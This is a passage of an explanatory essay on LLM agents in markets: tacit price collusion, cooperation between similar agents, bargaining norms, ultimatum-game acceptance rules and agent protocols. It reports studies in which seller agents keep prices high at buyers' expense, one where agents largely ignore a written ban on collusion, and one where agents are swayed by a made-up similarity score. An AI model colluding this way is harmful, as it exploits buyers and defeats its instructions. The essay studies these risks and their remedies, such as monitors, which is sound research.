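*The Q-learner's result depends on whether it kept learning during the game (8%) or not (2%).*

They conclude that differences in patience disrupt collusion, but their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that impatience alone lowers prices. The mixed pair's 10 per cent is close to the average of 22 and 0. If that is right, a market of equally impatient sellers would serve buyers better than a diverse one. The result on data has the same problem, because none of the main experiments had two sellers that both lacked the data. According to the formula, hiding prices from both sellers should weaken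 collusion at least as much as hiding them from one.

Sellers using models of different sizes took 458 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for two copies of the same model, but the price barely changed. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed, much as DeepSeek followed Gemini in Lee's market.

The number of sellers has a less consistent effect. In this study, five patient sellers hardly raised prices, and four raised them half as much as two did. But Lee's four Claude firms earned close to the monopoly profit, so having four sellers doesn't necessarily protect buyers.

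The same base model can behave competitively or collusively depending on how a firm uses it. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where every buyer goes to the cheapest seller. Agents that set a new price each round from the full record of past prices kept prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Agents that revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds, using summaries of past results, moved towards the competitive price. When agents with different set-ups competed, one sometimes posted a high price while the other learned to sell just below it, which could keep both prices above cost.

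Collusion depends most on whether sellers can see a rival's price cut and whether they care enough about the future to fear retaliation. Changing vendors affects prices mainly through the new model's habits, such as its opening price and when it stops cutting. All six of Lee's two-model markets have a concentration index $H$ of 1/2, but their collusion indices range from −0.11 to 0.92, so a regulator who only counted base models would miss the differences between them.

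### What do agents do when they know they are alike?

The agents in Lee's market didn't know which models their rivals used. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents receive such information. Nine models played a prisoner's dilemma after reading a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar the other player was to them. In games with no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected.

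Six models behaved as one might expect, never cooperating at a score of 0, always cooperating at 100, and reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 but not at all at 100. GPT-4o chose more or less at random, though it cooperated slightly more as the score rose. These figures are based on ten answers per model at each score.

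The case for cooperating with a similar agent can be put in terms of prices. Suppose that two suppliers earn 50 each if both hold a high price and 20 each if both cut it. A supplier that cuts alone earns 80, and its rival earns nothing. Cutting pays more whatever the other does. Now suppose that both plan to hold the price, and that if one agent decides to cut, the other makes the same decision with probability $b$. An agent that cuts can then expect

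$$20b + 80(1-b) = 80 - 60b,$$

which is less than 50 once $b$ is above one half. A sufficiently similar pair will therefore hold the price out of pure self-interest.

Evidential decision theorists accept this argument because an agent's own choice is evidence of what a similar agent will choose, but causal decision theorists reject it because cutting the price doesn't cause the other agent to cut. Kundu and colleagues found both kinds of reasoning in the models' written explanations. GPT-5.4 Mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, so it defected even at a score of 100.

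Their formal model covers everything from independent players to exact copies. In this model, two exact copies in a symmetric game must play the strategy that is best for both when both use it. The model also predicts cooperation in their version of the dilemma for any $b$ above one half, which is roughly where the six responsive models began to switch.

In one test, the models responded to the similarity score even though the prompt said it came from random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored it, and even they cooperated some of the time at a score of 100. When models judged one another's written reasoning, they reported much greater similarity than a comparison of their answers to a set of expert-level questions showed. An agent could therefore cooperate with a counterpart that isn't like it at all, or be misled by a made-up score.

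If the two players are rival sellers, cooperating means keeping prices high at the buyer's expense. In their explanations, the models mostly weighed their own payoffs and rarely mentioned the players' joint welfare, so they probably wouldn't consider a third party. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against users or outsiders, though none of their games included a buyer who could lose. They also found that cooperation based on similarity became much harder with more than two players, which offers some protection in markets with many sellers.

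Disclosing which model an agent runs on could help buyers predict a seller's likely claim, but it could also harm them by letting two sellers conclude that neither will undercut the other. Lee's results suggest that sellers don't need disclosure to avoid undercutting each other, since copies of Claude and Gemini kept prices high without it.

### Compatible demands without collusion

Ideally, buyers' agents in a market would be similar to sellers' agents, but sellers' agents would not be similar to one another. A shared base model can't achieve this when one buyer deals with several suppliers, because if the buyer's agent runs on the same model as each supplier's agent, the suppliers' agents also share a model. The buyer could use several models and match each supplier's, but the resource game gives little reason to think that matching would reduce clashes. Similarity between the two sides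 of a deal would have to come from something other than the base model.

Information is easier to separate. A buyer and a seller need to learn about each other's costs and needs, but rival sellers don't need to see each other's offers, so a marketplace could let the two sides of a deal exchange messages while keeping each supplier's offers private. By the formula from Keppo and colleagues, a price cut that rivals can't see is harder to punish and therefore more tempting. Private offers suit contracts that firms negotiate one at a time, but they would do little in a shop, where everyone can read the price.

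However, privacy makes it harder to agree on a fair division. In the example with two suppliers, the even split harmed the manufacturer because the agents ignored its alternative. Suppose the norm is instead to split evenly whatever a deal adds to the buyer's best alternative. If the second supplier's costs are 10 higher than the first's and it offers to sell at cost, the manufacturer can get a surplus of 90 without the first supplier. A deal with the first supplier adds 10, so that supplier claims 5 and the manufacturer claims 95. These demands are compatible, and the manufacturer gets slightly more than the roughly 90 it would keep if the two suppliers undercut each other.

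The norm works only if both agents believe the same alternative exists. If the first supplier's agent doubts that the other offer exists and claims 50, the deal fails. The manufacturer could show the offer to prove that it exists, but then the suppliers would learn each other's prices. A neutral platform might confirm that an offer of a certain size exists without naming the supplier or the date. This would settle the division and give rivals less to monitor.

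A written ban on collusion in the prompts of sellers' agents had little effect when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested it. The average collusion score fell only from 3.10 to 3.02, and the score for two copies of GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60. An automated monitor that could warn, fine or suspend firms cut the average score to 1.82 and the share of runs with severe collusion from 50 to 5.6 per cent. The monitor acted on what the firms produced and didn't need access to their prompts or models. In a market with private offers, such a monitor could see every supplier's prices without showing them to the other suppliers.

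## Can firms share a bargaining rule without sharing a model?

Two agents on different models can follow the same bargaining norm if someone writes it down. In the parts contract, both firms could put "divide by capital" in their agents' system prompts, and their claims of 60 and 40 would be compatible whichever vendors supplied the models. Copies of one model may share a norm without a written rule, but they also share blind spots and tend to press their claims at the same moment. Firms that use different models and a written rule might get compatible claims while avoiding most of these problems.

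But rival firms seldom agree on a norm before they negotiate, and training their agents in the same way doesn't guarantee that the agents will share one. Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of small learning agents with an algorithm called LOLA, in which each agent takes account of how its moves will change what the other learns, and then matched agents from separate training runs. These agents cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome. In the uneven Bach-or-Stravinsky game, different runs had settled on different concerts, and as a result many of the new pairs failed to coordinate.

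### Agents that accept more than one norm

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, one that can follow different norms in different circumstances. They built it from an older kind of agent that cooperates according to one welfare function and punishes a counterpart that stops cooperating. The new agent holds a set of acceptable welfare functions and works like this:

1. It picks one norm from its set, at random or by preference, and acts on it.
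2. If the counterpart does something else, the agent checks whether that behaviour fits a different norm.
3. If it does, the agent draws again from its own set.
4. If it doesn't, the agent treats the behaviour as cheating and punishes it.

The check in step 2 matters because an agent with a single norm can mistake a principled counterpart for a greedy one. In one of the experiments, such agents punished moves that served an impartial welfare function.

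That experiment used a grid game in which two coins appear at a time. The players can collect one coin only by stepping on it together, which benefits one player more than the other. The other coin belongs to one player, who can take it alone. A utilitarian agent always goes for the joint coin. An inequity-averse agent counts a gap between the players' payoffs as a loss, so it favors letting the disadvantaged player sometimes take its own coin without punishment.

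The table shows how well independently trained agents did. A score of 1 means the outcome was the best possible under at least one of the two norms, and 0 is what the players get when cooperation breaks down.

| One player accepts | Other player accepts only the utilitarian norm | Other player accepts only the inequity-averse norm | Other player accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the utilitarian norm | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
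| Only the inequity-averse norm | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing scored 0.12. Making one player adaptive raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player adapted. Swapping the two norms between the players instead raised it to 0.92, probably because each player's norm then favoured the other player. Similarly, in the parts contract, two agents that each apply the rule less favourable to their own client claim 40 each and reach a deal.

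In the Bach-or-Stravinsky game, adaptive agents failed to coordinate only if their sets of norms did not overlap. But agents that share a norm may still fail some rounds before they both choose it. If both draw at random from the same $n$ norms after every mismatch, they match with probability $1/n$ each time and lose $n-1$ rounds on average before matching. With five norms, that is four lost rounds. Two firms negotiating a single contract have no rounds to lose, so their agents would have to compare lists of norms in conversation before making any claims.

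Comparing lists of acceptable norms is harder for real negotiators than for these agents, which knew each other's payoffs exactly. A supplier's agent that doesn't know the manufacturer's costs can't easily tell whether a demand follows from a different norm or is just an excuse. Most large claims can be justified by some principle, so an agent with a long list will accept many of the claims a greedy counterpart might make.

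### Why each firm would like the other to be flexible

Flexibility also has a price when nobody cheats. Suppose the first player in the uneven Bach-or-Stravinsky game accepts both the utilitarian and the egalitarian norm, and the second accepts only the egalitarian one. They will end up at Stravinsky with 2 each, although the first player could have had 4 at Bach. If firms choose which norms to give their agents, their payoffs look like this:

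| | Second firm allows only the egalitarian norm | Second firm allows both |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm allows only the utilitarian norm** | 0 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
| **First firm allows both** | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1.5 |

*First firm's payoff, then the second's. The table ignores rounds lost while switching and assumes that two flexible agents choose each concert half the time.*

A firm does better to be flexible if it expects a rigid counterpart, and rigid if it expects a flexible one. The agents' game of claims has become a game of chicken between their owners. This is still an improvement, because adding a norm to its list never leaves a firm worse off against a given counterpart than clashing would, but it doesn't remove the incentive to hold out.

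Stastny and colleagues show that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. If two agents follow different norms and each norm is an equilibrium, neither agent can get more than it would under the norm that suits it less. In the example, the first player can get at most 2 and the second at most 1. An agent that does better than this against many norms is not playing an equilibrium strategy, so some counterpart can exploit it.

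### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

An agent can also keep its own idea of fairness and still make most deals. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an explanatory web page, describes a rule that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested for the ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses. The responder accepts any offer it considers fair. It accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer does no better on average than with a fair one.

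Suppose A claims 60 of the surplus of 100, and B thinks 50 each is fair. If B always refused, both would get nothing, but if B always accepted, A would have an incentive to claim 60 again, or 90. So B accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. A then averages slightly less than $60 \times 5/6 = 50$, so it gains nothing by claiming 60 instead of 50. About 17 per cent of such deals fail.

In general, if B thinks A deserves $f$ and A claims a larger share $x$, B accepts with a probability just under $f/x$, and the fraction of deals that fail is just over

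$$1 - \frac{f}{x} = \frac{x-f}{x}.$$

Claiming 55 loses about 9 per cent of deals. The next table covers larger claims and compares the rule with human refusal rates that Arbital quotes from an experiment.

| A claims | Deals that fail under the rule | B's average earnings | People who refuse such an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 17% | 33 | 21% |
| 70 | 29% | 21 | 55% |
| 80 | 38% | 13 | 73% |
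| 90 | 44% | 6 | 80% |

A averages about 50 in every row, while B's earnings fall as the gap widens, so B bears the whole loss. B still earns more than it would by always refusing, which would leave it with nothing. Yudkowsky's version makes A's average fall very gently, so a proposer that has honestly misjudged what B considers fair loses little. People are much harsher towards claims of 70 or more.

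Arbital suggests a reason for the harshness that matters in a market with many models. Suppose most responders accept an offer of 30 out of 100 with probability 0.7, which gives the proposer an average of 49. If more than one responder in 14 accepts with probability 0.9 instead, the proposer's overall average exceeds 50, and the low offer beats an equal split. A few lenient agents can therefore make low offers profitable even when everyone else follows the rule. Today's models seem to differ in this way. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, varied the stakes and the type of opponent in this game, and found some choices that maximised profit, some that resembled human play and some that gave away unusually large shares.

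### When both sides use the rule

B's rule protects B, but A may sincerely believe that it deserves 60, and so see B's demand for 50 as the excessive one. Suppose each agent knows the other's view and both use the rule. A sometimes gives in and offers a 50-50 split, and otherwise claims 60. How often can A give in without rewarding B for wanting more than 40?

If A offers 50, B gets 50. If A claims 60, B gets 40 with probability 5/6, an average of about 33. When A offers 50 with probability $q$, B therefore averages

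$$50q + 33.3(1-q),$$

which equals 40 when $q$ is 0.4. So A offers an even split 40 per cent of the time. In the other 60 per cent it claims 60, and B refuses one claim in six. Overall, 10 per cent of deals fail, compared with 17 per cent when only B used the rule. A averages 50 and B averages 40, so each gets what the other thinks it deserves.

This holds for other numbers too, because every deal that succeeds divides the full surplus. The share of deals that fail therefore equals the gap between the shares the two agents think A should get. In the thought experiment where buyers expect 40, 50 or 70 per cent depending on their vendor, a market divided equally among the three vendors lost a third of its deals. If all agents used the acceptance rule and knew each other's norms, the three pairings that clash would fail 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time, and the market would lose about 7 per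 cent of its deals.

The agents could also shrink the deal instead of risking failure, for instance by agreeing on a smaller order. Yudkowsky described this approach in a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, an agent thinks 12 each is fair, its counterpart thinks it should get 13 and leave the agent 11, and both get 8 if they don't cooperate. The agent refuses to take 11 and give the counterpart 13, because accepting would reward a skewed idea of fairness. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the counterpart, because the counterpart then gets less than the 12 it would have had from an even split. Stuart Armstrong proposed in reply that each side receive what the other thinks it deserves, which loses as little as possible. Others objected that an agent would then lose nothing by cutting its counterpart's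 share, and might do so out of spite or as a threat.

A small penalty removes that temptation and reduces payoffs only slightly. *Cooperative Oracles*, which extends the idea to more than two agents, gives an example in which two players could have 1 each, but each thinks it should get 1.1 and leave the other 0.8. For every unit by which a player falls short of 1.1, it wants the other to get 0.1 less than 0.8. The best outcome that both accept gives each about 0.77, compared with 0.8 under Armstrong's proposal.

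### What could go wrong with random refusals

The rule needs a visible offer, so it doesn't directly fit the Nash demand game, where B has to make its claim before it sees A's. Agents that exchange messages could use it if one side makes an offer and the other answers.

The rule also assumes that a refusal hurts the proposer. The 2013 post warns that an agent must account for the other side's alternatives. If A can take a refused claim of 60 to a second supplier that follows the same rule, it gets a deal 35 times out of 36 and averages about 58. To remove the gain from claiming 60, each supplier would have to refuse about 41 per cent of the time. The rule is therefore least effective in markets with many counterparts, and it suits firms bargaining over a specialised part better than firms selling standard goods.

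One commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post that recommends the rule for everyday use, argued that a fixed threshold ("I refuse anything below half") gives a rational proposer the same incentive to offer half. That is true when both sides agree on what is fair, but when they honestly disagree, a fixed threshold prevents every deal, while the random rule lets most of them go through.

Another objection is that whoever commits first keeps the advantage. A proposer could announce that it had fixed its offer before hearing about anyone's rule. The rule still works if the responder ignores the announcement and rolls the dice anyway, but a client looking at a single contract would rather accept 40 than take a one-in-six chance of getting nothing. A firm that signs thousands of contracts has a better reason to stick to the rule.

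The counterpart must also believe that the random draw is real. The post's author told his boss how likely he was to stay in his job for each possible performance rating, then rolled a die in private. Two negotiating agents would need something more reliable, such as a neutral platform that draws the number for both.

### Should developers agree on norms before deployment?

An adaptive agent and an acceptance rule both reduce the damage from different norms, but developers could instead prevent the mismatch. Stefan Torges argues for this in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with catastrophic conflict between AI systems. He writes about far more powerful systems than today's negotiators, but most of his argument applies to both.

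Torges points out that intelligence alone doesn't select one reasonable norm over another. Systems trained separately learn to do well against counterparts like the ones they met in training, and may do badly against others. He compares them to people from different cultures. In ultimatum games, the average offers of Western university students usually lie between 42 and 48 per cent of the money, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent.

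Developers also can't leave the problem to later, more capable systems. Those systems would need a rule for choosing among norms, and any such rule favours somebody, so they would face the same kind of bargain again. Developers are better placed to agree because they know that clashes would be bad but don't yet know which norm would benefit them, so any shared norm looks better to them than none.

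This ignorance could be real for today's vendors. A company whose model negotiates for both buyers and sellers has little reason to prefer a norm that favours buyers. The firms that deploy the negotiators usually know which side they are on, so vendors would reach an agreement more easily than their customers would.

Torges suggests that firms agree on measures such as a common welfare function with a policy for handling deviations, shared instructions for the people who rate an agent's bargaining during training, and plain-language guidelines for high-stakes negotiations. They could also run tournaments between their systems before release. He thinks such an agreement would largely enforce itself, because a developer that departs from a shared norm causes clashes that hurt its own system too.

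He also describes several obstacles:

- **Rivalry.** Developers may agree that they need a norm and still disagree about which one. If one of them is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to its choice. In a close race, each may lock in a different norm before seeing the others'. A requirement to test new systems against existing ones would help, but it would also reward whoever deployed first.
- **Competition law.** Torges notes that antitrust rules may apply to coordination between companies, and leaves open how much they would allow.
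- **Clients who want a tougher agent.** An agent that accepted every proposal would never cause a clash, but it would be so easy to exploit that developers probably wouldn't build it.

The last obstacle is that a vendor may gain by making its agent tougher than the shared rule, which weakens the claim that the agreement enforces itself. If every other agent insists on exactly 60 to 40, a vendor whose agent asks for 65 only loses deals. If the others are flexible or leave safety margins, the tougher agent wins a larger share for its clients. The firms in the supply-chain study had a similar reason to exaggerate their patience. A strict common norm is therefore more stable than a forgiving one, but it fails more often when somebody misreads the facts.

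### What agent protocols fix today

The standards that connect agents don't yet include a bargaining norm. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) examines the two most prominent. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol links an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which more than 150 organisations have adopted, lets agents find one another and exchange tasks. Both protocols govern how messages travel, but not whether the resulting deal is efficient or fair.

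Albayaydh and Zhao tested what happens when a protocol also fixes the form of an offer. Two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods, and each agent valued a different good twice as highly as the other good. The best division gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a joint value of 400, while an even split of both goods is worth 300. In one condition the agents simply talked. In another they had to send offers in a fixed format, and in a third a program also checked every message against the protocol's rules.

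| | Free conversation | Fixed format | Fixed format and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: deals reached | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: value of deals | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout: deals reached | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout: value of deals | 76% | 84% | 83% |

*Thirty trials per cell. The value is a percentage of the best possible 400 and covers only trials counted as deals.*

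The effect on failed deals is small and uncertain. The smaller model was recorded as failing in three of its 30 free conversations, but the transcripts showed that two of those had ended in agreements the software missed, so its true success rate was about 97 per cent. The researchers had planned to include pairs of different models, but they report results for each model separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether a common format would help mixed pairs more.

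The free conversations produced almost exactly 75 per cent of the value, the same as an even split would. Defaulting to an even split prevents clashes, but it can waste a quarter of the value, and if every vendor adopted it, they would all make the same mistake.

A common protocol also doesn't make models behave alike. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. Llama 4 Scout did this in all 30 trials and Llama 3.1 8B in only one. The item went to the right bidder every time, so checking only the outcome wouldn't have revealed the difference.

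Agents from different organisations may agree on a format and still fail to make a deal. In *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026), agents negotiated both the task and the protocol for their messages. Agreement on the task stayed below 7 per cent in every main condition. Copies of the same model were not always the best at agreeing on a protocol.

Help from outside the model can have a much larger effect. *Diversity Without Fidelity* reports one negotiated ending in 180 runs under the basic set-up, and none in 135 runs with the models' built-in reasoning switched on. With the same protocol plus a component the paper calls a ledger, 141 of 180 runs ended in a negotiated agreement. The gain depended on the model. At least 13 of every 15 runs succeeded with Gemini and DeepSeek, compared with between 5 and 13 with GPT-5.2.

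A marketplace can go further and propose the deal itself. *Agoran* (2025) describes a marketplace for managing 6G mobile networks, where a mediator recommends a proposal and part of an agent's score depends on whether it chose the same one. Like a coin toss that both sides can see, the recommendation helps the agents settle on the same deal without sharing a model. But the score penalizes any departure from the recommendation, so agents that follow the mediator closely would also follow its mistakes.

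### Does a common rule bring the old risks back?

Different models that follow the same written norm will still interpret the facts differently. Their failure rate would be closer to the 24 per cent for agents with independent readings in the earlier example than to the 1 per cent for agents with nearly identical readings. An even split avoids this problem because it leaves nothing to interpret, but it ignores who contributed what.

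The acceptance rule would recover much of the difference. If both agents used it, knew each other's readings and left no margin, the failure rate would be the average amount by which A's reading exceeds B's, counting cases where it doesn't as zero. In the same example, with independent readings, that average is about 6 per cent. The models could still make separate mistakes, which protects a market from failing all at once.

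The risk of a shared failure therefore depends on how vendors share the rule. Torges mentions that a third party might develop a bargaining module that every developer builds into its systems. Such a module would make negotiators compatible, but a bug or an exploit in it would affect as many deals as one in a shared model. If vendors share only a text and implement it separately, a bug in one implementation affects only that vendor's systems. A flaw in the text would still affect them all, but lawyers and customers can read a text and object to it, which they can't do with a model's weights.

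The risk of collusion depends on what the rule fixes. A standard that gave every seller half of the surplus would stop sellers from undercutting one another, as in the example with two suppliers, and a competition authority would probably see it as an agreement on margins. A standard could instead specify who makes the first offer, how to break a tie and how often to refuse an offer that seems unfair, without setting a price. But B needs some idea of what A deserves before it can refuse, and if that idea doesn't account for the buyer's other suppliers, a common procedure would protect the same inflated share.
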